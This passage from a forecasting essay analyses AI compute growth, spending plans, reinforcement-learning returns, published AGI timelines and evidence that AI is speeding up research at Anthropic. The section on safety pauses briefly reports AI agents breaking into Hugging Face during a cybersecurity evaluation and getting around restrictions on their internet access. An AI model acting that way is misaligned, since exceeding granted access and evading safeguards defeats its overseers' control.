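| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

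Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times delayed the cluster to about 2035. The delay is five years, rather than the roughly two years from adding one for each tenfold increase, because delays accumulate in Epoch AI's calculation.

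The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI uses a central figure of eight months per tenfold increase and considers four months plausible. Developers can also shorten the wait by building faster or by applying for permits before they have the money to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. A developer's training runs can keep growing for another year or two after growth in its total compute slows, if it gives them a larger share of its chips.

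So far, growth in spending has sped up instead. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their compute faster than the industry because they mostly rent it, and they have been taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to other users. At the end of 2025, they used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute.

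A company that uses a small share of the world's AI compute can grow its compute faster than the total, as RL could when it was a small share of training compute. A company that already uses 20% can outgrow the total by at most a factor of five (0.7 OOMs). Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years, by the end of 2030. If the supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 80% by the end of 2028. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

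### What spending plans imply for 2027 to 2030

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, but it can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely.

The industry is still building quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

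Compute growth is getting harder to pay for. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after the results.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, still expects a marked increase in capital spending in 2027, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year. Oracle, however, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Oracle is one of OpenAI's main suppliers, so its plans directly affect how fast OpenAI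 can grow after 2028.

OpenAI's compute spending targets have changed a lot. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of committing $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. In February 2026 the company's target was about $600 billion by 2030 (CGTN, 2026, for both figures). By July the target had risen to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, but Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this total may include infrastructure that the February target left out.

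Even the largest of these totals implies a slowdown. The table assumes that each total covers 2026 to 2030, that OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, and that its spending grows at a constant rate after that. It also assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, the historical rate Epoch AI gives for AI chips. The last column applies Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule to a horizon that doubles every seven months when compute grows fourfold.

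| Total spending to 2030 | Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45 times | 1.9 times | 15 months |
| $750 billion | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 14 months |
| $856 billion | 1.65 times | 2.1 times | 13 months |

Growth is unlikely to be this even. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, not much slower than the threefold annual growth of 2024 and 2025. But if spending also grows 2.5-fold in 2027, it can grow by only about a third a year from 2028 to 2030 within the $856 billion total. Compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

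OpenAI could raise its target again, as it did in July. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 and to burn another $40 billion in cash, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If revenue kept tripling, OpenAI could afford far more than $856 billion. But a Bernstein analyst estimates that its disclosed compute deals add up to just $614 billion by 2030, even if every project goes ahead on time, according to 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026). The analyst expects annual spending to peak in 2031.

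Power and memory could make the slowdown worse. Large power plants take two to three years to build, so much of the capacity available in 2028 depends on projects already under way. Memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If memory stays scarce and expensive, a dollar may not buy 30% more compute each year. Demand could also fall short. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, but in December a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates appeared alongside The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

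### How likely a slowdown is, and how much it delays

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and considers exponential growth in compute feasible and likely to continue until 2030. It lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. But growth could slow and still be exponential. In a later analysis of developers' share of compute, Epoch AI estimates that once developers can no longer raise that share, sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Spending is already near $1 trillion a year, so this would be possible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

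Compute growth therefore still looks more likely than not to slow to between twofold and 2.5-fold, starting in 2028 or 2029. The slowdown is unlikely to start in 2027, because companies have already ordered much of the equipment. Growth would fall to a quarter of the old rate, as in the 2025 forecast, only if spending almost stopped growing. That could happen if investors lost confidence, but it shouldn't be the central case.

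The table shows how both slowdowns affect when the 50% horizon reaches one working year (2,000 hours), starting from 16 hours in May 2026. The milder slowdown cuts the horizon's growth to 60% of its old rate, about what a fall from fourfold to 2.3-fold compute growth implies.

| Trend before the slowdown | No slowdown | 60% of the old rate from January 2029 | A quarter of the old rate from January 2028 |
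|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | September 2028 | September 2028 | September 2030 |
| Every 4 months for a year, then every 7 | September 2029 | February 2030 | September 2034 |
| Doubling every 7 months | June 2030 | May 2031 | September 2037 |

With the milder slowdown, the end of RL's catch-up causes a longer delay than the slowdown in total compute. Going from four-month to seven-month doublings adds 21 months, and slower compute growth adds another 11. With the severe slowdown, slower compute growth causes the longer delay, adding more than seven years to a forecast that already assumes seven-month doublings. In either case, if AI hasn't reached a milestone before compute slows, it becomes less likely to reach it in each year that follows.

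### Pauses for safety and security

RL can also slow for reasons unrelated to returns or supply. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had put RL training aimed at deployment on hold for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training involving tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

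A pause delays progress by roughly its own length, or by less if the developer uses the chips for pretraining in the meantime. Pauses of a few weeks are minor compared with the delays in the table, but longer ones could matter as much as a chip shortage. Pauses also make the data harder to interpret. If models released in late 2026 or early 2027 show smaller gains from RL, forecasters will need to check how much RL the developers ran before concluding that returns have flattened.

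## Why would arrival be likelier before 2030 than just after?

Nobody knows how much effective compute AI needs to automate research or reach similar milestones. If effective compute grows quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, it passes more of the possible thresholds in each year before 2030 than in each year after, so arrival is more likely in any one of the earlier years. A fall of a third to a half in the yearly chance after 2030 is easier to defend than the collapse found in some versions of this argument, partly because RL's catch-up, which supplied some of the fast growth, has probably ended already.

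### A share of the probability for each OOM

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a milestone needs up to 12 OOMs more effective compute than AI had at the start of 2026, and that every point in that range is equally likely. The range is about as wide as the one in Cotra's biological anchors. Each OOM then carries 8.3 percentage points of probability, and:

chance of arrival in a given year = OOMs gained that year / 12

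If effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the cumulative chance of arrival rises by 12.5 percentage points a year, compared with about 4 points if compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

The table compares two ways growth could slow from the first rate to the second. In one, RL finishes catching up at the end of 2026, which cuts growth to 1 OOM a year, and slower growth in total compute cuts it to 0.5 OOMs a year from 2029. In the other, both changes happen at the start of 2029.

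| | RL's catch-up ends with 2026, compute slows in 2029 | Both change in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2026 | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Chance in 2027 and in 2028 | 8.3 points each | 12.5 points each |
| Chance in each year from 2029 | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Total before 2030 | 33% | 42% |
| Median | End of 2033 | End of 2031 |

In both cases, arrival is more likely in the four years before 2030 than in the five years after, which have a 21% probability. But if RL's catch-up ends early, the peak is lower and the median is two years later.

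The difference matters more to someone forecasting at the end of 2026, who knows that the milestone didn't arrive that year. If RL's catch-up is over, the chance of arrival before 2030 is now 24% and the median is mid-2035. If the fast growth lasts through 2028, the chance is 33% and the median is mid-2033.

### Who has made the argument

Benjamin Todd made the case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He estimates that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. He expects compute and research staff to keep growing quickly until at least 2028, then run into shortages of chips, power and people. If growth in both slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. With the even spread above, that would cut the chance of arrival from 9 percentage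 points a year to about 3.

Todd concludes that if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived before 2028–2032, its chance of arriving in each later year is substantially lower. He thinks RL already takes up most training compute, but he doesn't expect the end of its catch-up to slow progress before 2028, because developers have found a new driver of progress every year or two. His argument therefore resembles the second column of the table. A forecaster who doubts that another driver will arrive on time should use the first column.

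Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, put the argument more bluntly in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come "this decade or bust", though he immediately softened "bust" to a lower chance per year afterwards. He argued that training compute, which has been growing more than fourfold a year, can't keep up that pace after 2030, and that by then researchers will have found the easiest improvements to algorithms.

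In the same essay, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032. If the yearly chance after 2030 is a third of what it was before, even odds by the end of 2032 require about a 45% chance by the end of 2030. That is high for someone who described himself as bearish on transformative AI in the next few years. The conflict arises because his 2032 date depends on an ability AI lacks, and developing it may take research time more than compute.

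Vladimir Nesov's version concerns raw training compute. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, he calculated that the largest training systems would grow about 2,000-fold (3.3 OOMs) between 2022 and 2028. Unless AI had a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding would then stop rising. Compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and the next 3.3 OOMs would take until about 2050. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in either stretch, the average chance of reaching it per year is almost four times as high in the first stretch as in the second.

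Commenters replying to Nesov disputed both the size and the timing of the slowdown. One expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year afterwards, which would make growth 2.8 times slower instead of 3.7. Another thought that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use larger training runs and to run out of experiments to do with existing chips. In the first column of the table, a two-year lag would add 8 points to the chance of arrival before 2031, so 2030 is only a rough boundary.

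A forecast posted on LessWrong in 2025 assigned probabilities of AGI directly to orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. It gave 10% to the next OOM, which developers would cross by 2027, and 20% to the one after, which they would cross by about 2030. The three OOMs after that got 50% in total but would take until 2045. The average probability per OOM was therefore about the same before and after 2030, but the probability per year fell from about 6 percentage points to 3 because each OOM would take longer. A later version of the forecast put the drop two years later, giving about 10% to each year from 2027 to 2032 and notably less to each year after.

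### Do published forecasts show a peak?

A forecast can give less probability to each later year without predicting any slowdown. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it first arrives in the second year is 9%, and in the third 8.1%, because it may have arrived already. A fall in each year's chance of arrival, given that the milestone hasn't arrived yet, would be evidence for the argument.

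Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has run the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* since 2020. According to Manifold's mirror of the question, the system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio. In February 2025, the median forecast was April 2030. By 20 June 2026, it was February 2033, with a 25% chance by March 2029 and a 75% chance by June 2041.

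The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI more strictly, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, had a median of 2047.

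Todd's October 2026 update gives rough probabilities for transformative AI, assuming no major pause. He puts 40% on a fast scenario, 30% on a medium one in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% on everything else, but warns that these numbers can shift by 25 points from day to day. The table assumes that the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2029 and the medium one covers 2030 to 2035. It also assumes a constant rate within each period for all three forecasts.

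| Forecast | Period | Percentage points per year | Chance per year if it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | To March 2029 | 9 | 10% |
| | March 2029 to February 2033 | 6 | 10% |
| | February 2033 to June 2041 | 3 | 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | To 2039 | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| | 2039 to 2050 | 1.8 | 2.6% |
| | 2050 to 2065 | 1.3 | 2.7% |
| Todd, October 2026 | 2027 to 2029 | 13 | 16% |
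| | 2030 to 2035 | 5 | 11% |

Only Todd's figures show a clear peak before 2030, and he based them on the argument. On Metaculus, the probability assigned to each year falls by two thirds, but the chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened already, hardly changes until 2033. The February 2025 Metaculus forecast looked more like a peak, with this yearly chance at about 16% until October 2026, 11% until April 2030 and 8% until 2038. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an automated coder dropped much more steeply, from about 11% a year before mid-2032 to 3% afterwards.

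In the expert panel's forecast, the yearly chance of AGI arriving rises until the middle of the century. The experts may reject the argument, or they may think AGI needs more OOMs than the fast years will add. Some of them may also expect a peak that doesn't show in the panel's medians.

The panel's early figures are probably too low. Its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The same experts gave only even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching eight hours from Mythos Preview's level takes 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Better calibrated forecasts of short-term progress would presumably also move some of the panel's probability for AGI earlier, though the demanding definition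 of AGI would still leave much of it after 2030.

### What could keep the yearly chance from falling

Effective compute also depends on software efficiency, which may keep growing when compute slows. With Nesov's rates for compute and threefold annual gains in software, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year before the slowdown. If software keeps growing at the same rate, that growth falls to 0.6 OOMs a year, and in the 12-OOM example the yearly chance of arrival falls from 9 percentage points to 5. If software slows in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the chance falls to 2 points.

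The smaller drop seems more likely for the first few years. The commenter who expected a lag guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. After that, a shortage of compute for experiments should slow progress more.

AI could also take over as the driver of progress. An AI 2027 co-author told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2025, in a reply, that he expected AI to do the work of a superhuman coder in early 2028. Algorithms would then improve so much faster that an advance that seemed due in 2032 might come later in 2028. This would cluster the probability even more, because progress through the remaining orders of magnitude would be fast if AI got far enough before growth in compute slowed, and would otherwise have to happen during the slow years. Todd describes the same two possibilities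 as a race between AI's contribution to research and the supply of money and human researchers.

A new training method is harder to fit into the argument, because it could arrive in any year. One LessWrong commenter estimated a chance of perhaps 8% a year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. In the first column of the worked example, the chance of arrival given no earlier arrival is 10.5% in 2028 and 5.9% in 2029. If a breakthrough adds an independent 8% chance to both years, the figures become 17.7% and 13.4%, and the drop from 2028 to 2029 shrinks from 44% to 24%. But Todd expects new methods to keep appearing only as long as compute and research talent keep growing. If he is right, breakthroughs would also become rarer after 2030.

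The peak depends on the assumption that the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 12 OOMs. If the last six OOMs are twice as likely to contain it as the first six, the yearly chance in the first column is 5.6 points in 2027 and 2.8 from 2029 to 2033. In 2034 effective compute enters the more likely half of the range, and the chance returns to 5.6 points even though growth is still slow. Someone who thinks today's AI is far from the milestone should therefore expect at most a small peak before 2030.

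An even spread also assumes that 12 OOMs will certainly be enough. Each year without an arrival narrows the range where the threshold could be, so the chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened already, rises from 5.9% in 2029 to 11% in 2037, above its level in 2028. A forecaster who puts a 30% chance on 12 OOMs not being enough gets yearly chances of 6.8% in 2028, 3.7% in 2029 and 5.2% in 2037. The yearly chance can stay low after 2030, as Todd and Dwarkesh Patel expect, only if there is a substantial probability that scaling current methods will never be enough.

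## Will AI research be automated before RL returns flatten?

AI may already speed up AI research enough to offset much of the slowdown that comes when RL compute can no longer grow faster than total training compute. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, flattening RL returns will slow AI progress less, because AI labour can find other improvements. But the acceleration may instead have come from Anthropic scaling up RL later than OpenAI did, and AI is far less reliable on real research tasks than on benchmarks.

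### How much help makes up for RL

At Ord's exchange rate, training compute adds 0.8 fewer pretraining-equivalent OOMs a year once RL's catch-up ends. Better software adds about 0.48 OOMs a year, going by Epoch AI's estimate of threefold annual progress. AI can fill the gap by speeding up that software progress:

required speed-up = 1 + lost growth / software growth

| What happens to training compute | Growth lost (OOMs a year) | Required speed-up of software progress |
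|---|---|---|
| Pretraining is flat during RL's catch-up and grows fourfold a year afterwards | 0.20 | 1.4 times |
| Pretraining grows fourfold a year throughout | 0.80 | 2.7 times |
| Pretraining grows fourfold a year, then all training compute slows to 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 3.2 times |

If RL flattens before AI can help this much, progress slows for a while but doesn't stop. Suppose AI needs 3 more OOMs of effective compute before it can speed up software 2.7-fold, and gives no help until then. Gaining those OOMs takes 17 months at the pre-parity rate of about 2.1 OOMs a year, or 28 months at 1.3 OOMs a year if RL's catch-up is already over. Partial help before then would shorten the 11-month delay. The delay would be much longer only if research requires skills that AI learns mainly through RL and can no longer learn that way.

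### Which parts of research RL can teach

RL needs tasks that can be scored, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. An engineer who rewrites a piece of training code can time it. A researcher who changes a training method can train two small models with the same compute and see which makes fewer errors.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel uses this feature of AI research to explain why he changed his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

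Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was publishing hundreds of new results and had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its model found in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has advanced furthest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, and he quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

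But Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of proofs is worth less to them than a new theory. AI developers mostly want methods that train better models, even if no one understands why they work. His 2025 forecast depended on AI learning on the job, which it couldn't do. The mathematics results showed him how far AI can get while still lacking other important abilities.

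He also gives the example of the transformer. Researchers published it in 2017, but his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many people had already seen the value of attention, its central component. An AI with knowledge of every neighbouring field could try combinations tirelessly and might find such inventions sooner.

This example benefits from hindsight, though, because we now know which combination worked. An AI in 2015 would have had to test many that didn't, and every test takes compute. AI that produces a hundred times as many ideas will speed up research much less than a hundredfold unless it is also good at choosing which ones to test.

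RL can teach that choice only where feedback takes little compute and time. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 research problems, with 100 attempts at each. If each attempt needs a one-GPU-hour experiment, the experiments take 100,000 GPU-hours. If each needs 100 GPU-hours, they take 10 million, about 3.6 times as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. Testing a choice of research direction may take months and a full-scale training run, and no developer can run thousands of those tests.

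Small experiments can substitute for large ones, but they sometimes give the wrong answer. Larger batches eventually gave Khatri and colleagues better results, but a model that learned only from short experiments would have rejected them.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

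Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of the information it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of pretraining and RL over time, training compute in many areas, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

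After weighing this against the other evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The people on the project disagreed, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also notes, but most accepted the central estimate.

Outsiders could have missed much of this acceleration because some of the strongest models were still unreleased. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

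AI's role in the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR reasoned partly by elimination. Research usually runs into diminishing returns, so doubling the pace of progress should require a large increase in some input. METR was confident that training compute hadn't begun to grow faster, while the use of AI had grown enormously. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR's guess of about 80% is for October 2026, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

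On a logarithmic scale, 80% of the acceleration is again a factor of 1.7. If the earlier rate was the 2.1 OOMs a year assumed above, AI adds about 1.5 OOMs a year. That is more than enough to replace RL's lost contribution in every row of the table. At the low end of METR's range, the factor is 1.2 and AI adds 0.4 OOMs a year, which is enough only in the mildest case.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. Since METR had seen Anthropic's RL data, this is some evidence that Anthropic's RL returns weren't about to collapse. But METR changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it got more information, and said it wasn't confident in its final view.

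Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of the limits. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

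The redactions are a reason to treat METR's estimate as uncertain, but probably not to suspect that it is too high. METR concluded that Anthropic's earlier public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

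### What the developers measure themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. These measures count different things, and none directly shows how much AI speeds up research.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
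| Anthropic's code output | Code that a typical engineer merges per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's staff polls | How many times as productive staff say AI makes them | About 12 in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's research intern | Whether AI can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached in September 2026, according to OpenAI |
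| OpenAI's agent use | Daily value of agent use by the heaviest tenth of its researchers | From about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026 |

The automation index bears most directly on when AI will automate research. Benjamin Todd extrapolated it and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the index's rise from 1% to 26% may mostly reflect work that was already easy to score. If the remaining work is harder to check, the rise could slow well before the index reaches 100%. The index also counts tasks that Claude leads under supervision, whereas a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to replace the supervisor.

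Code output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026) still inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That assumption is the weakest step in his inference, since AI can easily write more code than a task needs. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

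The staff polls gave the largest number but are probably the weakest evidence. They were informal Slack polls, and METR noted that people answered with little effort. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure of 12 was for staff with access to the most capable internal model, and was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR had also found in its own research that people are bad at estimating this kind of speed-up.

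Even an accurate answer would not show how fast the company improves its models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of fourfold productivity would mean Anthropic valued AI as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, whether in meetings, thinking or coding. In April 2026, Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

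More productive staff still have to share the same compute for experiments. If staff really were 12 times as productive and Anthropic's progress had only doubled as a result, each doubling of productivity would have made progress about 21% faster. That return would be poor, but not implausible if staff spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

### How AI does on real research tasks

The most direct evidence against rapid automation comes from the tasks researchers actually give to AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from internal company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools AI uses.

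Naam compares these figures with the time horizons that METR's chart would predict from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. The predicted horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times its figure. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the horizon on real tasks by more than a factor of 100.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, but someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applies, AI's horizon on real tasks is still three to four times shorter than the chart implies. That difference is about two doublings, or eight months of progress at four months per doubling. With a smaller adjustment, the difference is up to 21 months.

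An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard when answers are easy to check. OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours. If three attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 84% of the time, and a researcher with a good test could keep the one that worked. The true figure is lower because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, but AI can still be useful on tasks far longer than 16 minutes. Without a test, someone has to read every attempt, and Naam's figures are a better guide.

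Naam's evidence is therefore compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. An assistant that reliably finishes short tasks and sometimes finishes long ones could double a company's pace. Naam's figures are much harder to reconcile with an SAR in 2027, which the AI Futures Model's developers expected in November. If AI reliably completes only tasks of a few minutes or less, people still have to supervise nearly everything.

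Naam had little to say about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because Anthropic has the strongest evidence of acceleration but has made the least public about its performance on real tasks.

### Late RL scaling or help from AI?

METR's comparison period already includes OpenAI's rapid scaling of RL, so a doubling relative to that period seems to require something new. That reasoning works for OpenAI but may not for Anthropic.

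nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed this out in response to METR's report. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's public index came only from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. So each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the overall frontier didn't speed up twice. Most people attribute OpenAI's change to RL and Anthropic's to AI assistance. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's wasn't also the arrival of large-scale RL, a year later.

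There is good evidence that RL caused the earlier change. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested which growth curves best predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Three of its four measures had clearly accelerated, and reasoning models were responsible.

METR's finding about compute doesn't necessarily rule out a late catch-up at Anthropic. If METR meant that total training compute hadn't grown faster, RL's share could still have risen rapidly from a low base. METR saw separate figures for different kinds of training, so it may have ruled this out too, but no one can confirm that from the public version.

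Each explanation could also be true at a different time. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025 and much less by October 2026. Suppose these other causes accounted for 80% of the acceleration at first and 20% by the end. In the table, the first number in each product is the effect of RL and other causes, and the second is the effect of AI assistance.

| | Late 2025 | October 2026 | Once RL's boost is gone |
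|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance grows as RL's boost fades | 1.7 × 1.15 ≈ 2 | 1.15 × 1.7 ≈ 2 | 1 × 1.7 = 1.7 |
| RL explains all of the acceleration | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Benchmark scores are the same in both rows until RL's boost ends. In the upper row, returns to RL have already fallen, but AI's contribution to research has offset the decline. AI has contributed nothing in the lower row, so progress will halve when that boost ends.

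OpenAI's record is ambiguous in the same way. It had coding agents comparable to Anthropic's in 2026, yet its internal index rose only slightly faster than Epoch AI's public one had since late 2024. AI assistance may achieve little, or it may have offset a slowdown caused by parity. If parity cut OpenAI's progress from 2.1 OOMs a year to 1.3 and AI then made it 1.7 times as fast, the result would be 2.2 OOMs a year, almost the same as before. Pretraining growth also resumed at OpenAI, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

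Anthropic's larger Mythos models complicate its trend too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits METR's data with a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. It is a forum post and leaves out the smaller Sonnet models, so it is weak evidence, but it shows that part of a measured doubling could be a single gain from a bigger model. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

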